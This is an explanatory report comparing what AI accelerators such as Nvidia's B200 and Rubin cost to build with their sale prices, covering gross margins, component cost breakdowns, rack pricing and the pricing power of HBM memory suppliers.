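# Manufacturing cost versus sale price of AI accelerators

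## Sale price, unit cost and resource cost

An AI accelerator is a chip module designed for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The research institute Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them from Nvidia.

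Leading accelerators sell for several times what they cost to make. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so the goods it sold cost it about a quarter of what customers paid. The memory makers and the chip factory that Nvidia pays also charge more than they spend. An accelerator's cost is therefore different for the customer, for Nvidia and for its suppliers. This matters when forecasting AI progress from chip prices, because a smaller margin can lower the price without any advance in engineering.

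### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory, so it pays a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For leading accelerators, that foundry is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). TSMC builds Nvidia's circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and each wafer yields multiple logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before shipment.

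High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the logic die with data at the speed it needs. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die in the module. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities. Nvidia buys memory from all three, according to its annual report for fiscal year 2026. The stacks go to TSMC, but Nvidia pays the memory makers directly, so TSMC earns nothing on the memory itself.

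TSMC then joins the parts in a step called advanced packaging. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between memory and logic. Nvidia also pays TSMC for this work, and it pays contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble and test the final products.

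Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers and distributors, which buy accelerators, build them into servers or whole racks, and sell those on. Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, assembles products for Nvidia and also builds AI racks. The builders' margins are thin. Borecraft's blog post *AI server ODMs are running into awkward math* gives the gross margin of Quanta, a Taiwanese builder, as 6.85% in the third quarter of 2025, down from 8.58% in mid-2024, because the accelerators and memory that pass through its books cost far more than its assembly fee.

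The chain ends with the companies that run data centres. The largest cloud operators accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). An AI developer with no data centre of its own rents computing time from such an operator and pays a further margin. Google designs TPUs mainly for its own data centres, so most TPUs never have a sale price.

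TSMC and the memory makers in turn buy their machines from equipment companies. One of these, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

### One firm's price is the next firm's cost

The sale price of an accelerator is what a buyer pays the chip's designer for it. Its unit cost is what the designer pays suppliers to build one more, including their margins. Its resource cost is the labour, materials, energy and equipment wear used to build it, excluding suppliers' margins.

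When SK Hynix sells an HBM stack to Nvidia, the price covers the cost of making the stack and a margin for SK Hynix, but Nvidia records the whole amount as a cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. Those totals include the suppliers' profits. The increase reflects many more chips and more memory per chip, so it is weak evidence of how much suppliers raised their margins.

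Unit cost can rise while resource cost stays the same. Nvidia told investors in the annual report accompanying its *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) that it had paid premiums and deposits to secure scarce supply, and that these had raised its product costs. Such a premium buys priority but uses no extra silicon or electricity. Economists call the part of a price that exists because supply cannot expand quickly a scarcity rent. Scarcity rents can arise in AI accelerators because logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Components*. Nvidia's commitments to buy supply and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts explain most of the latest increase.

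Of the three figures, only the sale price comes from a transaction between designer and buyer, and large customers negotiate theirs privately. Designers do not publish the unit cost of a given accelerator, so analysts estimate it part by part. Resource cost is even harder to estimate because no company's accounts contain it. Subtracting the margins of TSMC and the memory makers still leaves in the profits of ASML and other equipment companies, which are included in the price of their machines.

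### Gross margin and the price-to-cost ratio

Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the cost of the goods sold:

gross margin = (price − unit cost) / price

Two formulas follow by rearrangement:

unit cost = price × (1 − gross margin)

price-to-cost ratio = 1 / (1 − gross margin)

| Gross margin | Unit cost per $100 of sale price | Price-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | 2 |
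| 60% | $40 | 2.5 |
| 75% | $25 | 4 |
| 80% | $20 | 5 |

The ratio of sale price to unit cost rises faster at higher margins. It goes from 2 to 2.5 as the margin rises from 50% to 60%, and from 4 to 5 as the margin rises from 75% to 80%. Near 75%, an error of one percentage point in the margin shifts the ratio by about 0.16, four times as much as the same error near 50%. Estimates of the cost of building an accelerator are therefore sensitive to the exact margin in the range where Nvidia operates.

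Markups multiply along a supply chain. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a designer sells a chip for $100 at a 75% gross margin, and that its suppliers average a 50% margin on what they sell to it. The unit cost is $25 and the resource cost is about $12.50. The buyer pays about eight times the resource cost, because the designer charges four times its unit cost and the suppliers charge about twice their own costs.

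Gross margin differs from profit margin because it excludes operating expenses such as research and development. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April 2026 lists revenue of $81.6 billion, almost exactly four times its cost of revenue of $20.5 billion. It lists research and development, at $6.3 billion, below the gross-profit line. A company that charged only unit cost could not pay the engineers who design its next chip, but unit cost excludes their salaries because those salaries do not rise when TSMC makes one more accelerator.

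Company accounts are also an imperfect guide to any single product. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was only 60.5% because it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations after the US government required a licence to export the H20 chip to China, its main market. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 71%. The reported figure also averages in gaming chips, networking equipment and whole racks.

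Estimates for one product avoid the averaging but involve guesswork. Nvidia's DGX H100 server contains eight H100 accelerators, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis put the server's price at around $270,000 and Nvidia's gross profit on it at almost $190,000. That implies a cost of about $80,000 and a price-to-cost ratio of about 3.4. The server also contains ordinary memory, processors and a case, so the ratio for the accelerators alone could well be higher.

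### Levels and rates

Price data can still reflect the progress of the technology reasonably well even if chips sell for four times their cost. Forecasts of computing power usually depend on how fast cost falls from year to year, and the ratio of price to cost at one moment does not measure that.

Suppose a fixed amount of computing capacity costs $1,000 to build today and $500 in three years. At a constant gross margin of 75%, its price falls from $4,000 to $2,000. The buyer pays four times the build cost at both dates, so price and cost both halve. If the margin is high but constant, someone who sees only prices can therefore tell how fast the cost of building chips is falling, but not how low it is.

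Price doesn't track cost when the margin changes. If the margin rises from 50% to 75% over those three years, the price is $2,000 at both the start and end, even though cost halves. If the margin instead falls from 75% to 50% and cost stays the same, the price halves, which looks like technical progress. In general, the growth factor of price equals the growth factor of cost times the growth factor of the price-to-cost ratio.

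Because accelerator chips change so much, the relevant price is the price of computation. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, which sold for $5,700 in 2016, with the H100, which sold for $34,000 in 2022. The H100 cost six times as much but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The usual measure is performance per dollar, which is computing speed divided by purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, a fall in gross margin from 75% to 50% would be a one-time gain equal to about two and a half years of progress, since margins can only fall so far, while costs may keep falling for decades.

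### Learning curves and why forecasters use prices

The standard tool for projecting such trends is the learning curve, also called the experience curve or Wright's law. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, described it for aeroplanes in 1936. It holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage, the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. Cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to a negative power *w*, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^*w*. Solar panels are the usual example. Their price fell by 20% with each doubling of installed capacity for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted the curve to 51 products. Their exponents imply a learning rate of about 38% for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built,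 and about 5% for wind turbines.

Many of these "cost" curves plot prices. Lafond and colleagues write that they would have preferred unit costs, but that these are often unavailable. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, likewise accepted either price or cost for the 62 technologies in their database. Sellers have good reason to keep unit costs private, while prices appear in catalogues and market surveys. Even a seller's accounts might not show how its costs changed. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, a retrospective by BCG, the consulting firm that popularised the idea in the 1960s, warns that accounting data often mislead, because the choice between booking an outlay as an expense or as an investment can distort the apparent change in cost.

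Prices are a fair substitute for costs as long as the two move in proportion. Lafond and colleagues note that the substitution biases the result whenever prices and costs grow at different rates, as happens when firms set prices with future learning in mind. BCG found early on that prices in some industries fell by a steady 25% or so per doubling of cumulative production, while in others they barely moved for years and then dropped steeply. *The Experience Curve-Reviewed* describes how a leading firm's margin widens during the flat period as its costs fall, until the margin attracts competitors. Price data would understate cost reductions during the flat period and overstate them during the drop.

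Chip costs are also hard to project through a sudden boom. Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law against a generalised Moore's law, on which cost falls exponentially with time regardless of output. Wright's law forecast slightly better, but the two were nearly indistinguishable because production in most industries had grown exponentially. If chip output suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while the generalised Moore's law would predict the same fall as before. The best evidence that experience lowers cost comes from a study of military production in the Second World War, cited by Our World in Data. Orders rose because of the fighting, not because weapons had become cheap. Prices fell faster as output surged, and the decline slowed again afterwards.

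### Takeoff and the cost of compute

Many people expect this kind of boom from an AI takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and economic growth. AI systems that do research would help build better AI systems, which would do more research.

Every turn of that loop uses compute. Developers need accelerators to train new models, test ideas, and run the AI systems that take over the researchers' work. Compute is already their largest expense. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown. If the price of compute halves, the same budget pays for twice as many experiments or twice as many AI researchers running at once, which could speed up the takeoff, at least where compute is the limiting factor.

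That calculation assumes that the additional accelerators exist. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three HBM suppliers were effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. While the shortage lasts, a cut in Nvidia's margin would leave its customers with more money but would not by itself increase the supply of memory.

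## What it costs to build one accelerator

In *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Epoch AI estimates the unit cost of the B200, an accelerator in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, from what suppliers charge for its parts. Epoch AI compares that cost with reported sale prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The estimate covers the finished module (the logic dies, the HBM, the package that joins them and a few parts mounted around it) but not the server.

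### Logic dies

TSMC charges by the wafer, so the cost of a die depends on how many working dies each wafer yields. The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each, because lithography machines cannot print a much larger die in one exposure. Epoch AI estimates that a 300 mm wafer made on 4NP, the TSMC process used for the B200, costs $17,000.

Such a wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², which on paper is enough for 88 dies. Rectangles do not fill a circle, however, and the partial dies around the edge are worthless. Engineers estimate the number of whole dies with a standard approximation, in which *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* the area of the die:

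dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / 4*S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

For the B200, this gives 88 − 24, or about 64 dies. Each die costs $17,000 / 64, or about $266, before accounting for defects.

The die yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI takes 60% as the most likely value, with limits of 40% and 70%, based on large dies from comparable processes. The cost of a working die includes the cost of the defective ones, so it is $266 / 0.60, or about $440. Two working dies cost just under $900.

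Yield is low mainly because the dies are so large. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a die, so yield = e^(−*DS*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *S* is the die's area. A yield of 60% on 8 cm² implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, a die half the size would have a yield of 77%. Designers can recover some of the loss by building in spare circuits. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia's newer Vera processor has 91 cores on its die but needs only 88, so a die with up to three faulty cores is still usable.

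### Memory

The B200 carries 192 GB of HBM3E, the generation of HBM that preceded HBM4. Epoch AI prices it at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, with $15 the most likely figure:

192 GB × $15 per GB = $2,880

The memory in a B200 costs more than three times as much as its compute dies. Each B200 uses 2.4 times as much memory as the older H100, which has 80 GB, and the memory is of a faster type.

Each buyer negotiates its own HBM contracts, and prices vary with volume and contract length. Memory prices also rose steeply in 2026, so a B200 with recently bought memory may well cost more than $6,400 to build.

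### Packaging

In CoWoS, TSMC bonds the logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer, a layer of wiring beneath them, with thousands of microscopic solder joints. It then mounts each assembly on a substrate, a small board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board to connect to them. The wires between memory and logic are only millimetres long and densely packed, so data can cross them quickly.

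In the original CoWoS, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. The B200 uses a variant called CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the densest wiring and a cheaper material fills the space between them. This makes larger packages practical, and the B200 needs a large one to hold its two very large dies and eight HBM stacks.

There is no public price for this work. The cost of packaging a wafer depends on the area of the interposer, the number and height of the HBM stacks, the density of the wiring in the substrate and the amount of testing, all of which differ between customers. Epoch AI therefore works down from TSMC's revenue:

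1. Start with TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging.
2. Take the 70% to 85% of it that probably comes from CoWoS.
3. Take Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity, 63% to 70%.
4. Multiply by 1.0 to 1.3, because capacity counts wafers and Nvidia's wafers probably cost more than average to package.
5. Divide by the 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell accelerators that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship, allowing for the 25% to 40% higher packaging cost of the later Blackwell Ultra version.

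If advanced packaging brought TSMC $9 billion, for example, the midpoints of those ranges would leave about $5.3 billion for Nvidia's packages, or $1,120 for each of 4.75 million accelerators, before the adjustment for Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI's own result for the B200 is $1,100.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge. Epoch AI does not consider multipliers below 1.0 because it judges Blackwell packages unlikely to be simpler than average. But Nvidia is TSMC's largest CoWoS customer, and if it gets a volume discount, the true cost could be below the estimated range.

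### What a failed package destroys

TSMC can test logic dies before packaging them and discard the bad ones cheaply. A fault during packaging is much more expensive because nobody can reuse the dies and memory from a failed package, so one bad connection can waste two good dies and eight good HBM stacks.

Such faults are hard to avoid because each package has ten parts. If TSMC attached each part successfully 98% of the time, to take a hypothetical rate, all ten would succeed in only 82% of packages. That is near the middle of the 65% to 95% range that Epoch AI considers plausible for the B200's packaging yield.

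To get the cost of the losses, Epoch AI divides the cost of the dies and memory by the packaging yield. With a yield of 80%:

($900 + $2,900) / 0.80 = $4,750

That is $950 more than the parts cost, close to Epoch AI's figure of about $1,000. The packaging charge doesn't need this correction because Epoch AI divided TSMC's total packaging revenue by the number of good accelerators. The power components and circuit board don't need it either, because Nvidia's suppliers add them only after the package has passed its tests.

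About three quarters of the yield loss is the cost of memory stacks in packages that fail. Including those stacks, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about $3,600 of the B200's cost, well over half.

Epoch AI estimates the yield loss at $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to packaging yields of roughly 90% and 69%. Blackwell's packaging yields were low early in production and have since improved, but Epoch AI thinks they are probably still lower than those of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

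### The total and its range

The four amounts above add up to $5,900. Power-delivery hardware, a circuit board, assembly and testing make up the remaining $500 or so.

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| 192 GB of HBM3E | $2,900 | 45% |
| CoWoS-L packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
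| Power hardware, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

Epoch AI estimates the cost of building a B200 with a Monte Carlo simulation because most of the inputs are educated guesses. Each uncertain input has a probability distribution. For die yield, this is a triangle that starts at 40%, peaks at 60% and ends at 70%. Each run randomly draws one value for every input and adds up the cost. Across many runs, most totals fall between about $5,700 and $7,300.

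Combining the extremes would give a much wider range. A B200 would cost about $4,900 if every input took its most favourable value, and about $9,100 if every input took its least favourable. Neither extreme is likely, because when one input is unfavourable, another is usually average or favourable.

Some inputs also affect the cost estimate more than others. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their central values.

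| Input | Range, cheapest to dearest | Effect on the cost of a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 95% to 65% | −$740 to +$1,090 |
| HBM price per GB | $14 to $17 | −$240 to +$480 |
| Die yield | 70% to 40% | −$160 to +$550 |
| CoWoS charge, its four main inputs together | about $780 to $1,520 | −$320 to +$420 |

Uncertainty about packaging yield shifts the cost estimate by more dollars than uncertainty about any other input. In every row, the cost can rise further than it can fall, partly because costs are divided by yield, so a drop in yield adds more to the cost than an equal rise would save.

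A simulation cannot correct for a wrong input range. If HBM3E cost $25 per gigabyte, far outside Epoch AI's range, memory costs would rise by $1,920 and yield losses by $480, bringing the total cost to about $8,800.

Even that would be a small part of the sale price. At a cost of $6,400, the gross margin on the module is 79% at a sale price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. Epoch AI rounds this to about 80% and cautions that Nvidia's realised margin on Blackwell is probably lower. Most Blackwell revenue comes from boards, servers and racks, which bundle the accelerators with other components that probably carry smaller margins.

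### From the H100 to Rubin

Estimates of this kind first drew wide attention in 2023, when the financial firm Raymond James put the cost of an H100 at $3,320. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* compared that with street prices of $25,000 to $30,000 for the cheapest version. The headline gives profit as a percentage of cost, which sounds larger than a gross margin. Those prices are 7.5 to 9 times the cost, a gross margin of 87% to 89%. Tom's Hardware noted that the depth of Raymond James's analysis was unclear.

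Raymond James later estimated that the B200 costs about $6,000 to build. This falls within Epoch AI's range, which gives the estimate some support, although both outside estimates may rely on the same analysts' wafer and memory prices. The cost of an accelerator roughly doubled from the H100 to the B200, mostly because the B200 has two large dies instead of one and 2.4 times the memory.

Epoch AI's inputs also give a rough cost for the B300, the Blackwell Ultra accelerator that followed the B200. It has 288 GB of HBM3E, which costs $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. If the dies still cost $900 and 80% of packages work, dies, memory and losses come to about $6,500. Packaging at a 25% to 40% premium adds $1,375 to $1,540, and the smaller parts add perhaps another $500. The total is around $8,500. Nearly all of the increase over the B200 comes from memory, and higher memory prices in 2026 would raise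 the total further.

Buyers pay far more for an accelerator than it costs to build. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investment newsletter article, uses purchase orders for racks of 72 B300s to estimate the price of the accelerators in each rack at about $3.4 million, or $47,000 apiece. These were small orders, and the largest cloud companies pay less.

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, keeps the same basic layout of two very large dies and eight HBM stacks. Chu and colleagues describe the changes that affect cost. The dies use a newer 3-nanometre process, separate small dies handle communication with other chips, and the memory is HBM4, still 288 GB but with 2.75 times Blackwell's bandwidth. The package also needs a more elaborate metal lid and a stiffener to stop it from warping.

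Cost estimates for Rubin are less well documented than Epoch AI's for the B200. A breakdown that circulated in August 2026 covers a Superchip, Nvidia's name for a board with two Rubin accelerators and one Vera processor. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the board's cost at $38,902, including $24,297 for memory, without naming the analyst. The processor's memory accounts for $19,355 of the memory cost, and HBM4 costs $4,943 per accelerator. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026) also puts memory at 62% of the board's cost and the processor's memory modules at nearly $20,000.

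The memory total equals the processor's memory plus $4,943, the HBM4 cost given for one accelerator, but the board has two accelerators. Either the $4,943 covers both or the total is about $4,900 too low. In both cases, one accelerator costs at most about $12,200 to build. Everything on the board other than memory costs $14,605, so each accelerator accounts for less than half of that, or under about $7,300, plus at most $4,943 for HBM4.

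Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator sold in a rack to a large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. If the price and cost estimates are both right, the price is at least 4.5 times the cost, a ratio similar to the B200's.

### Servers and racks

Few customers buy a bare accelerator. When the H100 was current, the usual product was a server with eight of them, such as the DGX H100. At Raymond James's figure for one H100, eight would account for about $26,600 of the roughly $80,000 that this server cost Nvidia. The other $53,000 or so paid for processors, ordinary memory, network cards, power supplies, cooling, the case and the switch chips that connect the accelerators. The split is rough because the server figures come from SemiAnalysis, and the two firms may have separated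 accelerator costs from other server costs differently.

This product was unusual compared with an ordinary server. In *AI Server Cost Analysis*, Patel and Wong (2023) put the cost of a high-performance server without accelerators at $10,424 for a large buyer, including a margin of only about $700 for the manufacturer. Memory and storage chips accounted for more than half of that total. In AI servers, memory other than HBM accounted for less than 5% of the total, even though the DGX H100 held 2 terabytes of it.

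Nvidia now sells most of its leading accelerators in racks. An NVL72 rack links 72 accelerators and 36 processors so closely that they can work as one machine. The Rubin version also has 36 switch chips. Wistron and Foxconn assemble most of the circuit boards. Only they and Quanta have automated assembly for the Rubin trays, the drawers that hold the accelerators. Server makers then fit the trays into racks. Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia removed the internal cables from the trays, which Nvidia says cut assembly time from two hours to five minutes.

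The most detailed public figures for the Rubin rack come from Howard Kao, an analyst at Morgan Stanley. In May 2026 he estimated that a cloud company would pay about $7.8 million for one, compared with just under $4 million for a rack of B300s. The table combines his figures from Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026) and Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

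| Selected items, at the price the buyer pays | B300 rack | Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| 72 accelerators | about $2.5 million | about $4.0 million |
| Memory | $374,000 | about $2.0 million |
| Circuit boards | $35,000 | $117,000 |
| Rack builder's added value | $108,000 | $150,000 |
| Whole rack | just under $4 million | $7.8 million |

PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* points out that the $7.8 million is what cloud providers pay for the rack, so it already includes Nvidia's markup. Many headlines presented it as the cost of building the rack, and analysts call such a list a bill of materials, a term that normally means the cost of parts. The rack's price works out to about $108,000 per accelerator, roughly twice the price of the accelerator itself and about nine times the most the accelerator is likely to cost Nvidia.

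The cost of memory depends heavily on whether it is measured as Nvidia's cost or the buyer's. In Kao's main scenario, Nvidia buys the processors' memory modules and resells them at a 70% gross margin. He estimates that the rack would cost about $6.7 million, or $1.1 million less, if cloud companies bought the modules themselves. If they paid the same price as Nvidia, that saving implies that Nvidia charges about $1.6 million for modules that cost it less than $500,000. Nvidia's cost would then be a little under $9 per gigabyte, close to the $8 that SemiAnalysis, as cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated it paid in early 2026.

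Sources disagree on what else the memory line includes. Mujtaba describes it as the processors' memory and HBM4, while Tom's Hardware attributes about $1 million of it to storage chips. The Tom's Hardware description fits better with an accelerator price of $55,000, because HBM4 is built into the accelerator and Mujtaba's description would count it twice.

An estimate from the Chinese broker GF Securities is probably closer to Nvidia's cost. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) gives GF's bill of materials for the Rubin rack as $2.1 million but doesn't specify whose costs these are. The Superchip figures suggest they are Nvidia's. At $38,902 each, the rack's 36 Superchips cost $1.4 million, which leaves a plausible $700,000 for switches, networking, power, cooling and the frame. If so, buyers pay about 3.7 times what the rack costs to build. This ratio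 is lower than the B200's, as expected when accelerators are bundled with cheaper parts, and corresponds to a gross margin of about 73%, close to Nvidia's company-wide figure. However, some of the difference between price and cost goes to rack builders and other suppliers rather than to Nvidia.

GF's memory figures are hard to reconcile. TrendForce reports that memory would make up around 29% of the $2.1 million, or about $610,000, unless Nvidia reduced the amount in each rack. But GF put the processors' memory alone at $1.2 million in the original design and $586,000 with half the capacity, so the 29% share matches the reduced design much better.

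Rack estimates also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected the Rubin system's capital cost per accelerator to be about 45% higher than the B300's. By May, Morgan Stanley expected the rack price to nearly double. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein, another investment bank, then put the rack price higher, at $9.1 million, and forecast that HBM4 would reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the HBM4 in one Rubin accelerator would cost about $15,300, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for an entire B200.

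### What the estimates leave out

A bill of materials covers parts and assembly. Epoch AI excludes the costs of the B200's design and software, the network that connects it to other machines, and the data centre that houses it.

Customers pay for most of the network and the building, and would still do so if Nvidia sold its accelerators at unit cost. These expenses matter more for estimating the cost of computing than for estimating what Nvidia earns. Data Gravity estimates that a rack of B300s bought for about $5.0 million costs nearly $5.7 million once it is installed and connected in an existing data centre. Space, power and cooling then add $240,000 to $410,000 a year. Neither figure includes constructing the data centre, the central network switches or the storage.

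The B200's resource cost is lower than $6,400, because the figures for wafers, HBM and packaging all include the suppliers' margins.

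## What memory makers and TSMC charge above their own costs

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs Nvidia $6,400, about 90% of which goes to memory makers and TSMC. These suppliers' quarterly results make it possible to estimate how much of that money covers their own costs and how much is margin. Memory matters most because it is the largest part of the cost, and because its price rose so much in 2026 that Micron and SK Hynix now earn higher margins than Nvidia.

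### Why high-bandwidth memory is expensive to make

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. To build a stack, a memory maker etches vertical channels through each DRAM die, fills them with metal and grinds the die thin. It then bonds eight or more of the dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the accelerator.

Each added layer makes a stack more likely to fail. At a hypothetical 99% success rate for bonding each layer, 89% of 12-layer stacks would work, but only 85% of 16-layer stacks. The DRAM dies can also be faulty, especially on a new manufacturing process. Samsung's HBM4 yield was only about 50% in November 2025, according to 陳 (2025) in *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士*. Samsung said its yields were stable when it began mass production three months later, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung races ahead of SK hynix with HBM4 rollout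 to Nvidia*.

HBM also needs more silicon for the same amount of data. The vertical channels and the circuits around them take up space that an ordinary memory chip would use for storage, and failed dies and stacks waste more. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take up about 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. The other 78% of wafers supply 91% of the bits, so the ratio of wafer area per bit is:

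(22 / 9) / (78 / 91) ≈ 2.9

One gigabyte of HBM therefore uses almost three times as much wafer as one gigabyte of other DRAM. The same calculation gives a ratio of 2.5 for the end of 2025. TrendForce's percentages are rounded, so either ratio could be off by a few tenths.

### Memory's share of component spending

Epoch AI tracks what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on accelerator components by multiplying the estimated cost of each chip's parts by the number of chips made. According to its *AI chip components documentation*, it counts parts in the quarter when manufacturers used them, which is earlier than the quarter when the finished chips were sold.

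Epoch AI finds that HBM's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and logic dies stayed near 13% or 14%. Annual spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

| HBM's share of component spending | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
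| Central estimate | 52% | 63% |
| Range if only HBM's cost is uncertain | 48–56% | 60–67% |
| Range if HBM's cost is at one extreme and all other costs at the opposite one | 42–62% | 54–73% |

The narrower ranges do not overlap, but the wider ones do. The share could have stayed flat only if Epoch AI underestimated HBM's relative cost in early 2024 and overestimated it in late 2025. That is unlikely, since an analyst who misjudges memory prices one year will probably misjudge them in the same direction the next.

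Up to the end of 2025, the share rose mainly because accelerators carried more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM, while the B300 has 288 GB. In 2026, the price per gigabyte became more important.

### Why three suppliers can charge so much more than cost

An accelerator is useless without its memory. At a sale price of $35,000, Nvidia earns about $28,600 on a B200 that contains $2,900 of HBM. If it cannot get the memory, it loses that $28,600, so it would pay far more than $2,900 for the HBM rather than give up the sale.

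Only three companies can supply HBM in quantity, which weakens the competition that would normally keep the price well below that limit. The leader, SK Hynix, had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in the Tribune's *Samsung, SK Hynix stand to benefit* (2026). A supplier's product must also pass the customer's tests, and delay is expensive. SK Hynix charged around $350 for a 12-layer stack of HBM3E, while Samsung's average price was about $200, according to 陳, partly because late certification had pushed Samsung to sell some stacks cheaply to other buyers. The products are similar, so a gap that wide reflects access to Nvidia more than manufacturing cost.

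Demand for HBM began to exceed supply in 2025. Until early that year, advanced packaging had been the main bottleneck in accelerator production. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS lines, and memory became the main constraint. US export controls had recently closed the Chinese market, where Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. This freed some supply, but Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers were using nearly all HBM by the second half of 2025.

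Ordinary memory then ran short as well, which gave memory makers another reason to raise HBM prices. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production capacity, so a company that makes more HBM gives up revenue from ordinary DRAM. This opportunity cost rose quickly in 2026. Contract prices for server DRAM increased by 53% to 58% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia to raise AI server prices by more than 15%*.

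TrendForce (2025) put the earlier price of HBM3E at four to five times that of DDR5, the current type of server memory, per bit. HBM used about 2.5 times as much wafer area per bit, so a wafer of HBM brought in 1.6 to 2 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5. TrendForce expected the price ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. HBM now uses 2.9 times as much area per bit, so even at a price ratio of two, a wafer of HBM would bring in only about 70% as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5.

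TrendForce calculates that large DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter of 2026 and have been more profitable since. Memory makers can now tell Nvidia they will switch wafers to DDR5 unless it pays more for HBM.

### HBM prices in 2026 and 2027

The price of HBM has risen more slowly than the price of other memory because the three suppliers usually set it once a year. Most HBM shipped in 2026 therefore sold at prices agreed before the worst of the shortage, and the larger increase is due in 2027.

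SK Hynix agreed to sell Nvidia HBM4 in 2026 for around $550 per stack, according to 陳. That was more than 50% above its price for HBM3E, while its production cost per stack rose by 30%. If SK Hynix had a gross margin of 60% on HBM3E, for example, its margin on HBM4 would be about 67%.

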